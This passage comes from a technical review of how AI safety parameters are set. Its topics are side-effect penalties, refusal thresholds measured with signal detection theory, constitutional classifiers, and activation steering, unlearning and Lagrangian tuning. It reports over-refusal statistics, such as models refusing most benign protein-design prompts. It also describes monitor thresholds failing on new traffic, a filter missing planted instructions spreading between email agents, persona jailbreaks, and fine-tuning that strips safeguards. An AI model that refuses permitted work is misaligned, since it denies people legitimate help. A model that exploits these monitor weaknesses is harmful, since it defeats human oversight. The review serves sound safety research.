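Doing nothing is not always safe. If a car's driver lets go of the wheel on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent judged against a baseline of doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A very large λ would make matters worse by pushing the agent towards letting go of the wheel. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but such a policy can be slow to design and may not exist for every task.

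Some environments also make almost every action look drastic. If small movements eventually change the weather, an agent that predicts accurately will find that any movement leads to a very different world from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that such an agent will do nothing unless λ is small, and that a small λ may allow real damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, but an agent needs good prediction to avoid side effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, so that changes the agent didn't cause would largely average out.

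### Tests with language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents. Several overseers, such as smaller models or simple checks, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default, such as deferring to a person. This avoids learning the long-run value of every auxiliary goal, which would be very difficult for an agent that edits software.

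Overman and Bayati criticise the original AUP for offering no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. Their system adjusts λ as it observes failures, so the designer chooses an acceptable failure rate rather than λ itself. On a modified SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving reward. In both cases the failure rates closely matched the chosen targets.

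These experiments extend the AUP-style penalty well beyond grid worlds, but they don't show that a fixed, hand-picked λ would have worked. The adjustments also require feedback after each action on whether it caused harm. AUP was designed for side effects that nobody had specified in advance, and that feedback may not exist for them.

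## Where should a refusal threshold be set, and does it hold elsewhere?

A refusal threshold divides requests into those a system answers and those it refuses, whereas a side-effect weight influences every step an agent takes. A filter has an explicit threshold, which the developer sets on the harm scores from a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories). A chat model trained to refuse has an implicit threshold, which results from the training data and from choices such as the cut-offs inside the training reward. Researchers can estimate it only by observing which requests the model refuses.

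### Separation and the height of the bar

One system may refuse more harmful requests than another because it recognises them better, or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these cases with two measurements: H, the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and F, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. From these it calculates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

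c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. The theory assumes that harmless and harmful requests produce two bell curves of scores with equal width. The separation, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar above the midpoint between them, so a lower c means more refusals of both kinds. (This c has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient c used earlier.)

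For example, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6, and a c of about 0.52. Moving the threshold changes only c, and always lowers one error rate by raising the other. Reducing both requires a larger d′, which usually means a better classifier.

### A million requests, 100 of them harmful

Almost all requests to a chat model are harmless, so even a filter with a 1% false positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the filter above catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The table shows how these numbers change when a developer moves the threshold while d′ stays at 3.6.

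| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

Separating the scores of harmful and harmless requests more widely helps much more than moving the threshold. If the two averages were one standard deviation further apart, the filter could catch 94 of the 100 harmful requests with only 1,000 false alarms. The lower rows of the table depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, and real scores can depart from those curves in the extreme tails.

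Like β and λ, a threshold implies an exchange rate, in this case between needless refusals and harmful answers. Raising the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% catches 24 more harmful requests and adds about 37 needless refusals for each one caught. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds about 445 for each additional harmful request caught, and going from 1% to 5% adds about 5,300. Of these four settings, a developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 needless refusals should choose 0.1%, and one who considers it as bad as 1,000 should choose 1%.

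The right setting also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful instead of 100, there would be a tenth as many needless refusals for each extra harmful request caught. The first developer should then choose 1% as well, although neither the filter nor the developer's values have changed. Developers rarely know this base rate well, because measuring it requires a reliable way to recognise the harmful requests their filter misses.

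### Implicit thresholds move with the context

Many developers try to adjust a model's refusals through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested the effect of these instructions by giving 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Some kinds emphasised refusing harmful requests, for example, and others emphasised answering directly.

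The model mainly determined how well harmful requests were separated from harmless ones (d′), while the prompt mostly changed the refusal threshold (c). Average c was 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this drop in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

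More detailed instructions had a similar effect. When the prompts gave explicit conditions and a default for uncertain cases, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could easily be chance. A developer who writes a more careful safety prompt and sees more harmful requests refused may therefore mistake what is mostly greater caution for a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

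The evidence is strongest for the ten open models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30. The analysis also counts a clarifying question or a safe partial answer as a failure to refuse, so it can understate how well a model handles harmful requests.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) points out that a criterion measured on a benchmark with yes-or-no labels is relative to that benchmark. If researchers replaced the harmless requests with milder ones, F would fall and c would rise without any change in the model. The paper, which studies when models decide to act, also reports that training moved the criterion in four models without significantly changing their separation. Ordinary training on correct labels raised separation but also moved the criterion, so a developer who improves a model's judgement may have to recheck the criterion.

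Even irrelevant input can shift a model's refusal threshold. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests to 17 open models that accept text and images. The team sent each request once as text alone and once with a blank white picture attached, though none of the requests mentioned an image. Five of the models had an optional reasoning mode, which the team tested on and off, giving 22 settings in total.

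The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings. Ten became stricter and seven looser:

| Setting | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 87.4% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
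| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

In 14 settings, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, and they always moved in the same direction. The separation between the two kinds of request showed no clear change in 11 of the 22 settings, so the main effect was on the refusal threshold. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image.

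The direction of the shift was hard to predict. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with its reasoning mode off and slightly stricter with it on. A developer who measured refusals on text alone would therefore not know how the model treats someone who attaches an unrelated picture. These were open models without filters, so the results don't show how a commercial product with several safeguards would behave.

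### Explicit thresholds on new traffic

An explicit threshold is fixed, but the scores compared against it can still change. Developers usually set the threshold by running the classifier on a large pool of harmless conversations and choosing the score that flags, say, 1% of them. This ensures that the classifier will flag 1% of harmless conversations only if they are similar to those in the pool.

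Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether the thresholds of seven safety monitors hold on a different dataset. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, filtered by the same rules. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

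For a service with a million harmless requests, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to as much as 3.6% means up to 36,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A moderate change in traffic can cause this increase. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average harmless score only has to rise by about half a standard deviation. The two pools differed in ordinary ways. For example, 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages, and many of the LMSYS messages contained markers in place of personal details.

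A threshold can be fragile even on identical inputs if too many scores lie close to it. One monitor's scores bunched so tightly near the maximum of 1 that the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Rounding errors then decided some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next. Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

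Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a much larger failure in a filter for AI agents that exchange emails. The filter, DonkeyRail, is meant to catch planted instructions that spread from agent to agent. It compares each reply with the records the agent has read and raises an alert if the wording is too similar. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 11 of the 19 replies that spread such an instruction, but also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by the model GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 by GPT-6.1 Sol.

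Xiao then raised the threshold for each model, using a separate set of 192 legitimate replies and a rule that allowed at most three alerts. The resulting thresholds produced no alerts at all on those replies. On the new replies they did much worse:

| | Luna, default | Luna, recalibrated | Sol, default | Sol, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate new replies flagged, out of 192 | 70 | 15 | 98 | 69 |
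| Harmful replies caught | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 | none occurred | none occurred |

The actual false positive rates were 7.8% and 35.9%. Zero alerts out of 192 would have suggested a rate below about 1.6% if the two sets had been alike and the replies independent. The new replies used different request templates and source-record formats, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more. In an earlier round, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the recalibrated threshold produced no false positives but missed all 13 harmful replies.

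The filter's deeper problem was that no similarity threshold could reliably separate legitimate replies from harmful ones, because a legitimate quotation can resemble its source more than a harmful reply does. Nearly all the false alarms came from requests to quote a message or reuse a template, which people often make of an assistant. Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved copying, probably a larger share than in ordinary email, so the false positive rates do not predict those in a real inbox.

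Xiao also found that DonkeyRail's published error rates were wrong for all 21 versions of the classifier. The code had estimated each rate by drawing a line between nearby measured points instead of counting the alerts at the chosen threshold. For one version, it reported a false positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, when the actual rate was 1.5% (23 out of 1,500). Anyone who chose a threshold from the published figures would have misjudged its error rates even if the traffic had stayed the same.

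### One threshold for several models

A developer may also want to reuse a threshold when the model behind the filter changes. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, built a system that reads a chat model's internal state and calculates a score for whether the model should refuse. If the model answers but the score is above an upper threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal, and if the model refuses but the score is below a lower threshold, the system asks it to reconsider.

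Chang and colleagues set both thresholds separately for three small models using conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing a cut-off from labelled examples. The upper thresholds were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.70, and the lower ones were 0.39, 0.57 and 0.57. They then fixed the lower threshold at 0.15 and tried the same four upper thresholds on every model. The table shows results for the lowest and highest of these four, using harmful requests from the Do-Not-Answer benchmark and harmless ones from OR-Bench.

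| Model | Harmful refused at 0.70 | Harmful refused at 0.95 | Harmless refused at 0.70 | Harmless refused at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 73% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 76% | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 81% | 54% | 53% |

The same increase reduced protection by 17 percentage points for Llama and only 10 for Qwen2.5, while needless refusals fell little for either. The effect also depended on the requests. Qwen3-4B refused 96% of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, at both settings.

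Chang and colleagues conclude that a single hand-picked threshold can't replace one calibrated for each model. Their results support this when the single threshold is badly chosen, but an upper threshold of 0.70 did nearly as well as the calibrated values on all three models. The scores had already been rescaled for each model, which probably made a shared threshold work better than it would on raw scores.

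The lower threshold seems to have mattered more. Qwen3-4B refused 54% of the harmless OR-Bench requests with the lower threshold fixed at 0.15, and 46% with it calibrated to 0.57. A developer who tuned only the upper threshold would have barely changed the rate of needless refusals and might have attributed them to the model.

### Thresholds in deployed filters

Anthropic trains filters called constitutional classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of expert attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An updated version let through 4.4% of simulated attacks, compared with 86% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage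 points and required 23.7% more computation.

The 0.38 percentage point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. A needless refusal rate this low is hard to measure without a very large sample.

The successor reduces both drawbacks by working in two stages. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations, checks all traffic with almost no extra compute. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the whole exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

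Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that in December 2025 the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million requests, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the probe sent them all to the second stage, one in 550 of the requests reaching the second classifier would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 across all traffic. Its flags would therefore be far more likely to be correct than if it checked every request.

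The first-stage threshold therefore mainly determines how much computation the system uses, while the second-stage threshold determines how many people get a needless refusal. However, a harmful request that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. These weights don't seem fragile, since equal weights came close to the best result in a similar combination that the researchers tested.

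Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks of requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 0.036% | 28 | 8.8 |
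| Final system, probe then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The move from the first system to the last reduced both needless refusals and successful attacks, which suggests that the last system is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones and doesn't just use a different threshold. The last two rows are harder to compare because the final system refused more traffic than the two-classifier version, so part of its extra protection may come from a lower refusal threshold. The counts are also small, with one weakness in about 198,000 queries for the final system and five in 569,000 for the two-classifier version.

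Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction in refusals of harmless queries and says the new system uses about 1% more compute. The 87% depends on the 0.38%, which is an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations. The reduction is about a third if the starting point is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation. Their 0.05% also counts every refused request, including any that the filter was right to refuse.

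Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of traffic. The rate on public data was thus 1.4 to 2.8 times the rate in production, whereas Karne's monitors flagged more on new data than expected. A developer therefore can't correct for the difference in advance by assuming that real traffic will always be flagged less often, or always more often, than test data.

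OpenAI has also used filters in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first stage that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second stage that uses more compute and runs only on the conversations that do. They don't give its false positive rate. Biologists' harmless work would constantly trigger the second stage, but how much this affects them depends on how accurate that stage is.

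### Why a refusal rate alone misleads

An average refusal rate can hide a large burden on a small group. If one request in 1,000 concerned protein design and a filter refused half of those, those refusals would make up only 0.05% of all requests, but researchers in that field would find the system almost unusable.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of protein-design requests with 141 research prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of work, each on a different target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin under stricter controls (labeled "dual-use"). Across 19 models tested in May 2026, refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%.

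A ranking by refusal rate would put Kimi K2.6 at the cautious end, with 94.9%. But the three risk levels have equal numbers of prompts, so even if Kimi refused every prompt about pathogens and toxins, it must also have refused about 85% of the prompts about ordinary human proteins. Weidener and colleagues therefore use a measure called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

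A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. Kimi's J can be at most about 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and its refusals of dual-use prompts did not improve.

J has limits too. It depends on the refusal threshold as well as on separation, so two models with the same d′ can have different values of J. It also counts refusal of dual-use prompts as correct, even though Weidener and colleagues wrote those prompts as legitimate research. Nine of 18 leading models often responded to these prompts with partial help and caveats, which a count of refusals does not capture.

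A low refusal rate can be equally misleading. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and tried each one five times per model. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts, so their willingness to help with harmless research is little evidence of good judgement.

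A measured refusal rate may reflect the filters around a model more than the model itself. Every refusal by Anthropic's models on those 15 prompts came from content filtering in the surrounding system. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of the research prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Filtering may explain this difference, because an explicit filter with a fixed threshold would respond much less to a change in the system prompt than a model's own implicit threshold would.

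## How hard can a model's internal activations be pushed?

The filters in Anthropic's recent systems read a model's internal state but leave it alone. Activation steering changes it. At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B. These numbers are its activations, and together they form a vector with a length and a direction. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, a common method called contrastive activation addition (CAA) runs the model on many questions, each paired once with a sycophantic answer and once with an honest one, and averages the differences in activations. A program then adds this direction while the model writes:

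new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. The model needs no retraining, but someone has to choose α and the layer.

### The same strength at different layers

Suppose the added vector has a length of 5 and is perpendicular to the model's activations. If the activations have a length of 10, adding the vector turns them by about 27 degrees. If they have a length of 100, it turns them by only about 3 degrees. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation lengths grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, and that the pattern differed even between models of the same family. An α that works at one layer is therefore a poor guide to the right α for another, just as a β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

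A steering vector's length depends on the examples used to compute it. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that one vector can seem to steer better than another only because it is longer, so it rescales vectors to a common length before comparing them.

Mismatched units can also produce false discoveries. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw strength, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size. The apparent trend also depended on how the team scored the effect and on using the same layer and strength for every model. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend, although the corrected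 data don't rule out a moderate one.

A natural remedy is to express steering strength as a fraction of the activations' length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for each token, so a strength of 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as that token's activations. The fraction itself still had to be chosen, and the paper tests eleven values from 0 to 1.

Relative units make settings comparable, but the right setting still varies by model. Wu and colleagues first tried a relative strength of 1 at two thirds of the model's depth. Across the five model sizes, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed their steering test. They then used some of the concepts to choose a layer and strength for each model, and between 71% and 100% of the remaining concepts passed. The second test used more concepts, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.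 Still, every model did best at a layer about four fifths of the way through, rather than at the hand-picked two-thirds point.

Length may also be the wrong thing to control. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods that keep the activations' length unchanged. One rotates every token's activations by the same angle, while the other rotates long activations less than short ones. The two methods had different trade-offs between control and text quality, so constant length alone can't explain why some steering is more stable.

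### How much ability does steering cost?

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the intended trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on many personas and traits. As the coefficient increased, expression of the trait typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate value and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero. A few traits, mostly matters of style or formatting, benefited from higher coefficients.

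The usable range can be narrow. MELBO searches for vectors of a fixed length, called the radius, that change a model's later layers as much as possible, without being told which behaviour to look for. *arena4 0 capstone hyperparameter tuning for melbo*, a small, informal four-day project at the ARENA training programme, applied it to a model with one billion parameters. A radius of about 0.7 gave the most interesting results, but beyond about 0.9, less than 30% higher, the output was mostly nonsense.

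Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, carried out a more careful search on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It covered seven traits, each pushed up and down, which gives 56 combinations. For each one, Raj looked for the strength that changed the trait most without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount on any of three general-ability tests. The search could also select a strength of zero. Raj then froze every setting and tested it on new questions:

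| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Still changed the trait and met the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The effects on the traits carried over very well, with 23 of the 24 settings still shifting the trait at the one-point limit. The failures came from lost accuracy. Raj acknowledges that some of them may be due to the strictness of the statistical test, which a setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit. If steering changed whether 4% of 1,500 answers were correct, equally often for better and for worse, the interval would typically extend about one point below zero, so a setting that did no harm on average would fail about half the time.

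The permitted loss is a constraint level, and it protects only the abilities it covers. With the three-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a school maths test that wasn't among the three tests covered. That estimate is based on 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage closely tracked the relative strength of the push.

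Raj had chosen the strengths using questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely, a language-model judge scored three of the traits from 0 to 4:

| Trait | Pushed down | No steering | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended, but pushing against hallucination slightly increased hallucination, and pushing towards refusal slightly reduced refusal. These differences are small, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Still, the results suggest that a strength tuned on multiple-choice questions needs another test before anyone uses it in a chat. *SteeringControl* (2025) likewise found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

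### Capping instead of pushing

Uniform steering applies a fixed push to every token, including those that need no correction. On Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that as the coefficient rose, uniform steering moved activations further and the text became less coherent. Two methods with tighter control moved activations much less.

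Activation capping changes a model's activations only when they leave a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep chat models in their usual role. They recorded activations while models played up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. Their methods were similar to those of Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work on persona vectors linked character traits to directions in activation space. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these characters to the model's ordinary Assistant character. Models drifted away from the Assistant end in conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature, and they gave harmful answers more often when they had drifted.

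Steering harder along this axis can also produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one. A moderate push away from the Assistant made Qwen 3 32B invent a human life, including a birthplace in São Paulo. Extreme pushes made Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B write mystical, poetic prose.

Capping measures how far the activations lie along the axis and, if that value is below a minimum, τ, raises it to τ. If τ is 20, capping adds 6 to a value of 14 and nothing to a value of 25. The size of each correction follows from τ and the measured value, so it needs no tuning, though τ still does.

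Lu and colleagues chose τ from the range of values in 912,000 recorded responses, given either as the ordinary Assistant or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at various groups of layers, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% under attacks that assign the model a persona, with no overall loss on four ability tests. Before capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% cut.

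The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team chose the settings using the same attacks and ability tests that produced those results. They then checked the chosen settings in separate case studies, but these don't provide a new estimate of the success rate.

Unlike a raw τ, a percentile adapts to each model's units, but its value depends on the sample. If the recordings had included more role-play and fewer Assistant responses, the 25th percentile would have been different. In this sample, it was near the average for ordinary Assistant responses, and that average is a more meaningful target for other developers to copy than the number 25. Since about half of ordinary responses would fall below that average, the cap probably alters many of them.

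### Unlearning with a random target

Steering can also guide training. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) tries to remove dangerous knowledge by training a model to have meaningless activations when it reads text on a dangerous subject. Training minimises this sum:

(distance from c × u on dangerous text)² + w × (distance from the original activations on ordinary text)²

Here u is a random vector of length 1. The steering coefficient c sets the length of the target, and the retention weight w sets how strongly training protects everything else. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that raising c removed more of the dangerous knowledge but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

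A fixed c fails at some layers because the activations there are already longer than c. With c at 6.5 and w at 1,200, RMU worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on dangerous text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they started longer than 6.5, their length barely changed, and training never reached the target.

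The team's adaptive version sets the target length to β times the original length of the activations for the same text. With β = 5, the target length is 10 for activations of length 2 and 200 for activations of length 40. Scaling the target this way made unlearning effective at most layers. The table shows accuracy at layer 7, where the original method already worked. The biology and cybersecurity questions test dangerous knowledge and have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%.

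| Zephyr-7B | Dangerous biology | Dangerous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

The adaptive version removed more of the dangerous knowledge but also more of the general knowledge, so at this layer it may be a stronger setting rather than a better method. The results at later layers are more convincing because the fixed value failed outright there. Dang and colleagues report that they tuned β by hand, choosing from 2, 3, 5 and 10, but a developer can search for one β instead of a separate c for every layer.

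Scaling the target does not determine the retention weight, which can vary with the material to be forgotten. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) used ordinary RMU at the same layer for two datasets. The target length was 10 for one dataset, with a retention weight eight times the forgetting weight, and 15 for the other, with a retention weight four times the forgetting weight.

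### Defences that depend on the test settings

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, which may undo unlearning or make the model stop refusing requests. Several research groups have published defences meant to survive such training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) retested two of them and found that small changes to the test could make a strong defence look weak. Repeating the original attacks with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data, sometimes undid most of the protection.

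The developers had measured too few of the possible outcomes. They hadn't misreported their results, which fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. Averaging over more runs could still make a weak defence look strong, because an attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one. If an attack works on one run in five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success.

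The attacker chooses these numbers, whereas the developer chooses a steering strength or a retention weight. A developer who finds a good β can keep using it, but an attacker doesn't have to use the settings the developer tested. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which kinds of attack a defence should withstand, then search widely within those limits. *TamperTest*, a framework for such tests, also measures safety and ability throughout the additional training instead of only before and after it.

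The choice of measurements matters as much as the choice of attacks. One of the two defences looked weaker when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Its developers had meanwhile released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" That fault would be scored as a success on a test that measured only dangerous knowledge.

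## Can training or data choose the number instead of a person?

Developers usually tune a steering strength, a β or a side-effect weight by trying one value, looking at the result and trying another. A program can do much of this if the developer specifies the desired result instead of the number. The Lagrangian method does this for penalty coefficients during training, and conformal calibration does it for thresholds, using a set of example scores.

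### A weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method starts from a constraint level, such as at most 25 collisions per episode. The agent still loses λ points for each collision, but λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, which the program updates after every batch of episodes:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − limit), with a minimum of zero

The cost is whatever the constraint limits, here collisions, and η is the multiplier's step size. With η = 0.02 and a starting value of zero, three updates might look like this:

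| Update | Average collisions | Distance from the limit | Old λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

By the third update the robot's average is below the limit, so the penalty falls and the robot can take slightly more risk to earn more reward. λ stops changing only when the average equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the robot meets the limit without any penalty. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed coefficient is the special case η = 0, in which λ stays at its starting value.

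The step size affects how λ moves but, within limits, not where it ends up. In the earlier problem of minimising (1 − x)² while holding x² to 0.25, the right multiplier is 1. If the program solves for the best x before each update, step sizes of 1 and 7 both bring λ to 1, the first smoothly and the second after some swinging. At a step size of 10, λ never settles. By contrast, each value of a fixed coefficient leads to a different x.

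In the 70% classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes met the target and none of 20 fixed coefficients did, though a finer sweep might have found one that worked. The five step sizes that failed were the smallest, which raised the multiplier too slowly for the length of training. The usable step sizes covered more than four orders of magnitude. The constrained model classified 84% of examples correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. Adjusting the multiplier during training made each run about 5% longer, and under 2% longer in their sparsity experiment, which saves time overall if one run replaces several.

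If the multiplier λ keeps growing without end, the model probably can't meet the limit. A model that meets the limit on its training data may still violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection but reply that penalties have the same problem.

### Why the multiplier swings

The plain update responds to accumulated violations. In the run above, collisions fell from 60 to 35 between the first two updates, but λ kept rising because 35 was still above the limit. λ therefore peaks around when collisions come down to the limit, and the heavy penalty then pushes them well below it. λ falls until collisions climb back over the limit, and the cycle repeats.

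Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such swings, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks in a collection called Safety Gym. Their remedy comes from control engineering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms to the accumulated one:

λ = K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest rise in cost, with a minimum of zero

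The three multipliers K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. The plain update sets K_P and K_D to zero. If K_P and K_I are both 0.02 and K_D is zero, the same three batches of collisions give λ values of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.7, instead of the plain update's 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty starts higher and eases while collisions are still falling. The derivative term acts even earlier. If collisions rise from 15 to 22, a K_D of 0.02 adds 0.14 to λ although the robot is still under its limit.

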